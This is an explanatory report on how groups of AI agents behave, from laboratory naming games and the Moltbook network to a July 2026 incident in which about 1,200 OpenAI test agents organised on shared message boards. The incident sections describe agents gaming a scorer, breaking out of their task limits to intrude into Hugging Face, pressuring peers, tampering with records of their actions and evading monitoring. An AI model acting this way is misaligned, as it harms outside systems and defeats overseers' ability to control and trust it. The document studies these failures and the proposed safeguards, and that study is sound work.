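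The experiments covered four models and 11 pairs of words, chosen because they were likely to reveal social biases. Interaction between agents sometimes created a preference where single agents had none, and sometimes strengthened or reversed one they had. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three agreed on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of 10 72.0% of the time, and groups of 100 98.1% of the time. With 1,000 agents, the figure rounded to 100%. A few random early choices can decide the result in a small group but tend to average out in a large one.

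The group size at which the winning word became certain varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above that size, Flint and colleagues could predict the result with a mean-field theory, which treats the group as infinitely large. The theory tracks the share of agents with each history, rather than individual agents, and calculates how those shares change as agents meet at random. It also explained why large groups of Llama agents never settled on one word from some pairs, such as "old" and "young". In smaller groups, chance still affects the result, so the theory is not enough to predict it. An even simpler theory, in which each agent has a fixed preference, could explain how groups strengthen a bias but not how they create or reverse one.

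These results can be reconciled with the majority-force study, in which large groups often failed to agree. De Marzo and colleagues predicted whether agents would agree when each could see everyone's choice, whereas Flint and colleagues mainly predicted which word would win when agents met in pairs and remembered earlier meetings. A larger group can therefore be less likely to agree in one setting and more predictable in its choice in another.

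Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for any gap between the preferences of single agents and the group's choice. They distinguish this kind of misalignment from conflict with human values. Each of their groups consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other, so the critical sizes may not apply to teams that combine different models or to agents that communicate only within their own branch of a hierarchy.

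### Moltbook

Researchers can study the collective behaviour of agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for agents that launched in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, as people do on Reddit. Each agent's owner writes its instructions, so the agents are much more varied than those in the naming game. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents between January and October for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

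Several averages on Moltbook resembled those of human sites. A few posts attracted huge discussions, while most received little attention. The rate of new comments on a post was roughly inversely proportional to its age, and this held for posts from seven different months. However, a discussion ten times as long had only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. The researchers tested and rejected four explanations for this difference, including downvotes and the author's standing.

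Other patterns did not last. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. A simple formula for the number of comments per post fitted the launch period but not the full eight months. A forecast based on the first few weeks would therefore have been right about only some features of the network.

Two early studies disagree about how much the agents influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the average content of posts soon stabilised, but that individual agents hardly responded to feedback or to the agents they talked with. No lasting leaders emerged. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced their communities' norms. The findings could both be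 partly right if agents adopt local habits without the whole network converging. Neither study found the network-wide agreement that the laboratory groups reached.

It is also hard to know how much of this behaviour came from agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that a person with an access key could post on behalf of any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the platform. A security company found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. De Marzo and colleagues excluded spam-flooded posts, which held about half of the stored comments, from their analysis. The remaining data are good evidence about activity on the site, but weaker evidence about how agents behave without human intervention.

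### Agents that shared a wiki

A smaller population left a more detailed record. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a few small public wikis and used them to give other agents questions and answers. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames and used wiki records to reconstruct what each agent wrote and what it could have read beforehand.

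Agents copied each other's choices in proportion to how often those choices appeared in the activity they could see. If a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits, an agent that joined an existing page had about a one-in-five chance of choosing it. If a fifth of recent usernames contained the word "Scout", about a fifth of new ones did too. The agents' wording depended mainly on the page they were editing. When the most common wording on that page differed from that in recent edits elsewhere, agents used the page's wording 72% of the time.

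Simple models of copying reproduced the broad patterns. In one, an agent creates a new page 26% of the time, the observed rate, and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page. The model predicted that 8.4% of pages would attract at least ten agents, compared with 9.7% in the real data. A similar model of usernames produced 252 different name pieces, close to the actual 256, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had adjusted the model to match that number.

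None of these models can predict which name will become popular. "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June, apparently because some agents happened to use them first. This sensitivity to early use also makes such a population easy to steer. Anyone who writes on the wiki during a quiet period can influence all the agents that arrive next, without access to their prompts or the underlying model.

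### From simple choices to working hierarchies

The laboratory groups have little in common with a working hierarchy. Their members are identical, have no tools, cannot give each other orders and choose between options with no right answer. In the majority-force study, every agent sees everyone's choice, whereas a sub-agent in a hierarchy may see only its own prompt.

Agents also tend to copy one another when some answers are better than others. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents guessed locations and received payoffs. Language-model agents copied one another more than human players did, but those that copied more did not earn much more. The correlation between copying and payoff was 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two statistical search methods. The agents seem to have copied others' locations regardless of how well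 those locations had paid.

The majority-force theory also suggests a risk specific to hierarchies. An agent responds to the majority it observes, and De Marzo and colleagues note that a minority can seem larger than it is by producing more content. Sub-agents often learn about one another only through their orchestrator. If the orchestrator passes on one side's views more fully, it could make that side look like a majority when it is not. The population studies did not test this.

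A chain of command may also make a group harder to predict. The theories work well for large populations because random choices by many agents average out. An orchestrator's choice does not average out, because it affects every agent below it, so 1,000 agents under one orchestrator could be as unpredictable as the orchestrator.

### Forecasts made in advance

Most of these studies explain behaviour that had already happened. The wiki models, for example, came after the full record was public. The laboratory studies come closer to forecasting, since they calculate a group's behaviour from the responses of individual agents and compare the result with simulations. However, their published accounts do not describe any predictions sealed in advance.

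*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) reports sealed forecasts of a group's average behaviour under attack by adversarial agents. The researchers based these forecasts on records of the group operating normally. They made forecasts for three strengths of attack in groups of 12, and defined success as an error of no more than 0.05 in at least two of the three. The forecasts agreed with how often the agents took the actions in question.

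This is the best evidence here that a group's response to an attack can be predicted in advance. The test was only partly blind, because the researchers had used results from similar attacks to choose the type of model. They also forecast only average behaviour, not how long the attackers would need to take over the group.

Forecasts worked better when they were based on records of a group rather than tests of one agent. In one scenario, a forecast based on a single agent overestimated the average for a group without attackers by 0.18, so the study used group records instead. A company that has never run the group would not have such records.

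Small errors can also accumulate. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) distinguishes between predicting each decision in a record of real events and generating a whole sequence of decisions. In a generated sequence, one mistake changes the situation that the simulated agents face next. A model that predicts most individual decisions correctly may therefore still be wrong about the group's final state.

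### Regular laws and chance histories

Collective behaviour may be predictable, because a few numbers can describe very different populations. One formula fitted nine models from three companies, and copying in proportion to what was visible explained three kinds of choice on the wiki. On Moltbook, attention to posts faded in the same way each month. An engineer who had measured a model's majority force and bias could calculate whether a group was likely to get stuck and how many stubborn agents it would take to tip it.

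The same formulas also imply that a group's behaviour can be hard to predict. When a group has two stable states, its history determines which one it is in, so two groups with identical members and instructions can hold opposite opinions. To predict a group's opinion, a forecaster would have to know how the group started and who influenced it along the way. Near a tipping point, adding one or two agents could change the result. The formulas may therefore correctly identify the possible outcomes but not which one will occur.

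The large groups that Flint and colleagues simulated were so predictable partly because every run began with empty memories. Under the theory, agreement on either word would be stable for some word pairs, so a group that had already agreed on the less common choice could have stayed with it. Teams of agents that run for months accumulate files and habits, which makes their starting point matter more than that of a team that begins afresh for each task.

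Changing the model can also invalidate a forecast. Single agents of Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly identical preferences. Yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents agreed on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups agreed on "his". A company that updates its model would have to measure the agents' responses again.

Growth might also change what a group can do. In the essay *AI*, baronca, a researcher who studies swarms of agents, suggests that ten agents may add little until an eleventh makes a useful division of labour possible, and that a thousand may need roles or hierarchies. baronca calls for scaling laws for groups, like those that relate a model's performance to its size. The population experiments could not have detected such a change, because their agents could choose a letter, a word or an opinion but not create a new role or take command.

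## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

The agents that shared a wiki in May and June 2026 mostly copied one another. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents divided up work, gave one another assignments and made rules, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone on a security test. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days, agents broke into computer systems and tampered with records of their own actions.

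In the ExploitGym test, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, which proves that it succeeded. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own isolated environment, and gave some of them enough budget to work for days. About nine in ten of the agents that found the shared channel ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards switched off.

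### How the investigators worked

Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the other with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. This second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

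They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. It also gave them the contents of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether any agents were missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and attributed another six to agents in the transcripts.

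Nobody could read all this material in six days, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident. Sol made mistakes that the investigators noticed only later, and it often accepted the agents' own views of what they were doing. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts of who led whom.

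The evidence comes from one company, one test and mostly one model. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. For example, it withheld the size of the agents' budgets and allowed only 30 direct quotations from their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions did not affect their conclusions, except where noted. They had no access to the research model, so they could not test whether its agents would organise themselves again.

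### From one request to 53 agents

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked on a shared channel whether anyone had an idea. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more agents joined after OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July.

Other agents had started a message board about five hours before the main one, but it never became as popular. The founder of the main board did not know about it. Chance may have helped determine which board became more popular, as in the naming game. But the boards worked differently, so the main one may simply have been easier to use.

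Within hours, the group had a general way to work out the correct answers without solving the tasks. But most agents had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the correct answer. The group's largest projects over the next few days were attempts to get around this imagined check. Sharing information among hundreds of agents did not correct the mistake, much as agents in *AgentsNet* did not challenge false ideas about the shape of their network.

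### A coordinator with a larger budget

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder was running low on budget, so it sent its notes to the new agent, reasoning that the new agent could "take over research". The notes were a stable intermediate stage in Simon's sense.

The founder had no authority to give its successor, only notes. The successor became a coordinator by assigning work, reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself. It had made 31 assignments by early afternoon on 9 July and eventually made hundreds. Most concerned ways to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer.

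Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators emerged. These estimates are uncertain, partly because they combine two methods of recognising an assignment.

Agents that took on this coordinator's assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even at 17%, the coordinator's assignments would have reached about 200 of the 1,200 agents.

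### Recruiters and volunteers

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the coordinator often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter. The recruiter looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. This created a chain of command from coordinator to recruiter to volunteer.

In one such project, agents tried to find out how the scorer worked. An agent stops running soon after it submits its work, so it cannot watch the scoring. One agent suggested that those about to finish could arrange for information to reach the board after they had stopped. Several tried this on 9 July. Interest then faded until the coordinator revived the project and put three agents in charge of it in turn. The attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, a recruit received suggestions and files, apparently from a dozen or more agents, and its experiment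 revealed a small detail about the scorer.

The group had thus done something no member could have done alone, even though nearly all its members ran the same model. This was possible because the agents finished at different times, so those still running could act on what a finished agent had found. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this ability.

Recruiters sometimes applied pressure. One agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds, and added "please honor commit". The reluctant agent's reasoning indicates that it gave in, though Wijk and colleagues are not sure that it ran the experiment.

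Many volunteers believed they had little to lose. They had already seen an answer obtained by cheating, which they called being "poisoned", and they expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large budget left judged its own chances to be close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The scorer did not check for this, so these agents could still have passed. They sacrificed themselves partly because of the group's mistake and partly because they wanted to help others.

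At least one agent put its own task ahead of the group. It had proposed the experiments on the scorer and prepared one itself, but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

The group could also learn from a volunteer's failure. On 9 July, an agent agreed to try something that might crash its environment and promised to report back. When it stayed silent, others grew more certain over ten minutes that the damage was permanent, then told everyone not to repeat the test.

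### Rules and how well they worked

The agents developed a small vocabulary for managing what they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, STOP to tell them to end an activity, and VETO to block a proposed action. The "owner" of a task or file was the agent responsible for it.

In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A second agent had a copy, but the team's rule allowed only the owner to write to that location. No person had written a procedure for an absent owner, so the agent based one on how another agent had handled a similar emergency. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

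A veto could also restrain the group. One agent asked permission to email the owner of a restricted dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that issued the veto had apparently found the first way into Hugging Face, so its objection to deceiving a person did not extend to breaking into a company.

Other rules, including holds, failed. Nothing on the board enforced a hold, so it worked only when agents read it and chose to comply. One agent found that, despite its hold, something had changed in a shared code store, so a job it had planned might run the wrong program. Another noted that many agents were violating a hold, but kept to it anyway.

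One agent announced a risky action, said it would proceed unless someone vetoed it, and went ahead when nobody replied within about 40 seconds. Most agents would not have read the message in that time, so their silence did not mean they agreed. The countdown for the missing file followed the same procedure with better results.

Agents kept duplicating work, even with coordinators. At least three agents separately made the same technical advance before the version that others adopted appeared, perhaps because those three had not shared easy-to-use instructions. Agents also misled one another. One predicted when a wave of restarts would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the restarts came much later than predicted.

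The agents addressed some problems by changing how they communicated. As the board's main list became too long to read comfortably, they began using personal mailboxes, which limited what each agent had to read. One agent created a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but no agent used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. A further mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes another agent had inspected and copied it. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

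On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. This led agents to start signing important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check that they came from the same sender as earlier ones. Nineteen agents published the keys needed for this in under two and a half hours, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures also could not show that the signer had any right to give orders.

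### The move to Hugging Face

The intrusion grew out of the group's research on the scorer. Early on 11 July, an agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By the afternoon, around 60% of the messages and files were about the attack.

An agent that gained deeper access that afternoon soon became a new coordinator, assigning others to separate "lanes", or lines of work, and at least one more agent did the same. The earlier coordinator sent some assignments but did not lead the attack. It was looking for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test programs, and appeared to disengage when other agents found none.

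Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them (at least 480) joined it. The total of about 700 participants also includes roughly 170 to 220 agents that found the board later. The other 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part, some because they had stopped running before the attack began.

*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) mistakenly gives 533 as the number of attackers. It also states that around 50 agents declined to join, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that decided against taking part altogether, and some of the others may never have considered it.

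Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the majority force that De Marzo and colleagues measured, but conformity may not be the only cause of the sudden rise in participation. Agents that joined later had also learned that the method worked, which gave them a reason to switch regardless of what most others were doing.

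### What the agents wanted

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues, however, conclude that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several motives.

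| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common motives, so the two accounts differ mainly about which mattered more. The analysis assigned each agent a primary motive, which was to understand the scorer for about 60% and to get solutions or records for about 30%. These groups are hard to separate, because an agent might read a record of another attempt either to copy the solution or to see how the scorer had judged it. The investigators also had no time to check the classifications closely.

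The history of the board supports Wijk and colleagues. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers but believed the scorer would reject them, so stolen answers would have helped little. A way to satisfy the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so these agents had a common project. They would have had less reason to divide the work if each had only been looking for its own answer.

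Leech and Fraser describe two-thirds of the new attackers as motivated by power-seeking. Their figure matches the 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials. However, an agent may seek access only to pass its test, and about nine in ten had one of the two other primary motives.

### How hierarchical the group was

Axios described the group as a "sprawling hierarchy" with a "new boss", and Leech and Fraser call it a hierarchy based on merit. The agents did specialise. Some were recruiters, some owned shared files, some watched for restarts and some worked on particular parts of the attack. But an agent can watch for restarts without being told to, so these roles do not show how much some agents commanded others.

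The assignments are better evidence. Agents gave work to other agents, which passed it on, and the recruiters formed a level between the coordinator and the volunteers. This was a much clearer example of a hierarchy than the Gemini 4 Argon agent that briefly directed its peers.

It covered only part of the group, though. The first coordinator sent about a tenth of the assignments. Of the 30 agents sampled, 21 had never received work that traced back to it. Only 25 of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour seemed to do so because of an assignment or a division of labour. Many chose their own part of the work after reading the board.

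The messages support the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues sorted those from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files and the entries they could not classify.

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as assignments, plans and holds | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Only about one message in 18 was classed as mainly about coordination. The true share was probably higher, because messages were sorted by how they began, and an order sent as a reply would have been counted as information. At least one of the first coordinator's assignments was sent as a reply.

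The coordinators also lacked the powers of an orchestrator. They had not started the other agents, which had their own tasks, budgets and instructions from OpenAI and could ignore a coordinator's messages. The coordinators' influence came from useful discoveries, a large remaining budget and other agents' habit of helping. The leaders changed when the most valuable discovery changed.

Some agents seemed to defer to the group more than to any leader. One reluctant volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." Others asked the board for consent before acting. The agents are probably best described as peers with a shared forum, in which several temporary chains of command formed and overlapped without a single agent at the top.

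### The loss of the coordinators

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. Investigators ranked 11 agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all 11 had stopped by early that day. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

The evidence cannot show whether losing its leaders reduced the group's activity, because other changes could also have reduced it. Many ordinary participants disappeared with the leaders. Those that remained had less reason to continue, because the intrusion had revealed little about the scorer, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was and did not examine how the transcripts ended.

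The events do show that the group could reorganise itself. On 13 July, another agent became an important coordinator and helped introduce signed messages. Later, a new set of agents found the board and began signing their messages too. The position of coordinator and at least one rule therefore outlasted the agents that had led the attack.

It is still unknown how much worse the group worked without its leaders. Dochkina's group provides better evidence, because it recovered quickly after losing its best-connected agent while the other agents kept running. But that group was small and had no long projects to lose track of. A closer test would stop the coordinators of a large group, leave the others running, and compare the result with stopping the same number of other agents.

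### Impossible tasks and training to cooperate

The agents' instructions clearly limited them to the specified weakness. Every agent received this restriction directly, unlike the workers in Xu and colleagues' office tasks. Many discussed it before working around it, so better delegation would not have stopped them.

Impossible tasks seem to have started many agents on this path. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

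A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which is more than the share that no model has solved. Either models found some correct answers by unintended means, or the estimate is too high.

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. OpenAI attributes this partly to persistence, since agents that rarely gave up tried increasingly unsuitable methods. An agent that runs longer also has more time to find a message board, so the pattern does not show that longer reasoning by itself makes an agent more willing to cheat.

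The agents looked for help because their tasks were impossible, and their training helps explain why they cooperated so readily once they found each other. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and its other leading models also learn to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents had used improvised channels instead, and training had reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply.

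Earlier groups of agents had used message boards in May and June. They were separate groups, because each run ended and its agents kept no memory of it, although Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agents had "worked together for months" before the attack. The July board started empty because OpenAI had erased the earlier messages on 6 July, when it replaced the system that held them. A tendency that the model had learned could still carry over, since OpenAI had trained it during the months when the earlier board existed.

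The July organisation was therefore only partly spontaneous. Nobody specified a coordinator, recruiters or vetoes, but OpenAI's training had rewarded cooperation, sometimes through unofficial channels. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. It based this view on a review of old training records, and has not reported a comparison with a similar model that lacked the training. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover this question.

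Of the 1,196 agents that the investigators' search found on the board, only 122 ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not publish how many Sol agents it had started, so this does not show that they were less likely to join than agents running the research model. If there were few Sol agents, they could have been just as likely to join.

### "Swarm" or "tribe"

Most accounts call the group a swarm, while OpenAI calls it an "agent collective". Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that it was a tribe. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as ants follow a scent left by other ants, whereas members of a tribe share norms, imitate those with prestige, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast them.

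Much of what happened on the board fits Morris's description. The HOLD rule was a norm, agents followed those that had made important discoveries, and volunteers risked their own tasks. According to the records, one agent inspected another's mailbox and copied the idea, which is how customs spread among people. Signed messages lasted long enough for later arrivals to adopt them.

Other events look more like a swarm. Within hours, hundreds of agents abandoned their projects and joined the attack, many without an assignment. According to Morris, street mobs also form this way, through local contagion. The same group could behave like a tribe when it managed a shared file and like a swarm when news of a breakthrough arrived.

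Morris also claims that these behaviours emerged in the same steps as in human evolution. One group over five days is little evidence for this. The agents had learned from human writing, so they did not have to invent vetoes, mailboxes and signatures. Nearly all of them also ran the same model. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggest that similar models working on similar tasks share a background that people would have to build up.

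The choice between "swarm" and "tribe" matters most for judging how fragile such a group is. Morris notes that a few compromised members can lead a whole swarm astray, whereas identity checks and shared rules should protect a tribe better. The July group had only the beginnings of this protection. Just 19 agents had published keys by the end of 13 July, and agents still acted on confident but mistaken forecasts from others.

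### What surprised the investigators

Cotra later listed five ways in which the incident differed from what she had expected before the investigation began. The 1,200 separate agents had found one another. OpenAI had already announced that several models were involved, but Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started the others. The agents had also used several active message boards, whereas she had taken reports of agents leaving notes to mean that they occasionally saw one another's files.

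The agents' aims also surprised Cotra, who had expected them to be stealing answers. The other two surprises were the agents' willingness to take risks for one another and their efforts to manipulate records. The investigators discovered the manipulation only on their second-to-last day at OpenAI.

This list is limited evidence about whether anyone could have predicted the incident, because Cotra wrote it afterwards, had made no formal forecasts and had started from incomplete public reports. But it shows that a specialist could misjudge a group's size, aims and organisation even after learning that the group had carried out an attack. If the investigators had examined only a few transcripts, they might have kept some of those assumptions.

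Cotra judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also expected that leading agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months. The July record cannot confirm these personal judgements about a trend. The agents mostly tried to fool an automated scorer and seldom reasoned about hiding from people.

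OpenAI could have foreseen some of what happened from its own records. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using another message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the importance of the agents' communication.

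Those warnings gave OpenAI reason to expect that agents would try to communicate again. They gave much less indication of how the agents would organise. The copying models that fitted the wiki agents might describe how quickly other agents joined a popular project, but they cannot represent an agent that appoints recruiters or invents a veto. Forecasting those roles would have required tests in which many agents shared a channel and had several days to work on a common obstacle.

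## Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

After the July incident, OpenAI changed how it trains and monitors its agents. Others have proposed remedies ranging from a ban on large swarms to courts for agents. Researchers have tested few of these ideas on large groups of agents, so the evidence for most of them comes from experiments and incidents that show a failure but don't test the remedy.

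### What developers changed

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) links the incident to four tendencies in OpenAI's models: cheating to raise their scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was also cautious because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

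OpenAI now isolates agents more strictly from the internet and from its own networks. Automated monitors read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or tests. By November, monitoring covered all internal tool use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

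Earlier detection would have mattered in July. The agents started their main message board on 8 July, but the alert that exposed them came on 19 July, the day they gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitors, and a group that misbehaved in a new way would be a harder test of them.

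OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the missed warnings of May and June. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

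Two changes to training address the causes of the incident more directly. One is the use of new graders that reward agents for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This could remove the reason many agents came to the board, but it might teach them to give up too soon. An agent often cannot tell an impossible task from one that nobody has solved yet, as the Navier–Stokes problem was before agents solved it.

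The other change teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In July, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission.

OpenAI reports that these measures bring significant costs and delays to its research, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computation during development at 20%. eWeek adds that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during tests.

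In November, OpenAI also announced that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI for regarding the problem as "mostly prosaic". Most of the measures would indeed also apply to an agent working alone. The clearest exception is the training against unauthorised instructions.

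### Limits on size

A simpler proposal is to keep groups of agents small. *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) reports growing concern about agents that work together outside their instructions. *It’s the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, believes that agents need a person to watch over them and that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten".

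A limit of ten agents would have prohibited all five large engineering projects of 2026, including the C compiler that 16 agents wrote. Supporters of large teams can also cite Martin's 1,000 agents, which proved Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated groups will eventually dominate uncoordinated searches for software flaws, but its own swarm of 45 agents did about as well per token as independent agents searching the same code. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team did not improve results on many tasks. A ban would therefore most hinder work that can be divided into many parts that a computer can check.

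Such a law might also have failed to prevent the July incident, because OpenAI had started the agents as separate tests, each with a team size of one. To cover them, the law would have to count every agent that could reach the others through any channel, including channels the company does not know about. Small groups can cause trouble too, as three agents did when they started the conflict over programming languages.

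A limit on each agent's budget would be easier to enforce, because the company running the agents already measures and pays for their computation. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident had used extremely large amounts of reasoning, and the first coordinator gained influence partly because it could keep running. However, a limit would also restrict agents working on long, difficult tasks, which need large budgets.

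Davenport's point about human attention is harder to answer, because even the independent investigators needed an AI model to read the July messages. Davenport rejects leaving such monitoring to other agents, but OpenAI's safeguards increasingly depend on automated monitors. Accepting large groups of agents means accepting some automated oversight and the mistakes it makes.

### Clear authority and appeals to a person

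Other failures came from uncertainty about who was in charge. The agents rewriting one program in three languages had received contradictory orders, and the July agent accepted a "GO" from a peer that had no authority to give it. Designers could specify who may authorise each kind of action and require agents to report conflicts they cannot settle.

Anthropic's experiment gives some support for this, because many of the agents that made peace asked for a person to decide. But some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest instead, so a peaceful settlement still needs someone with the authority to approve it. Paliskara and colleagues found that leads helped teams only in some settings, so naming a leader is not enough.

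The main drawback is the time people spend answering agents' questions. If 1,000 agents each raise one question a day and each answer takes five minutes, the answers take about 83 hours, or the daily work of ten people. Agents therefore have to settle small disputes among themselves and pass on only serious ones, but the July agents show how badly they can judge what is serious. Anthropic describes a tension between developers wanting agents to work without supervision and wanting them to stop when a situation is ambiguous.

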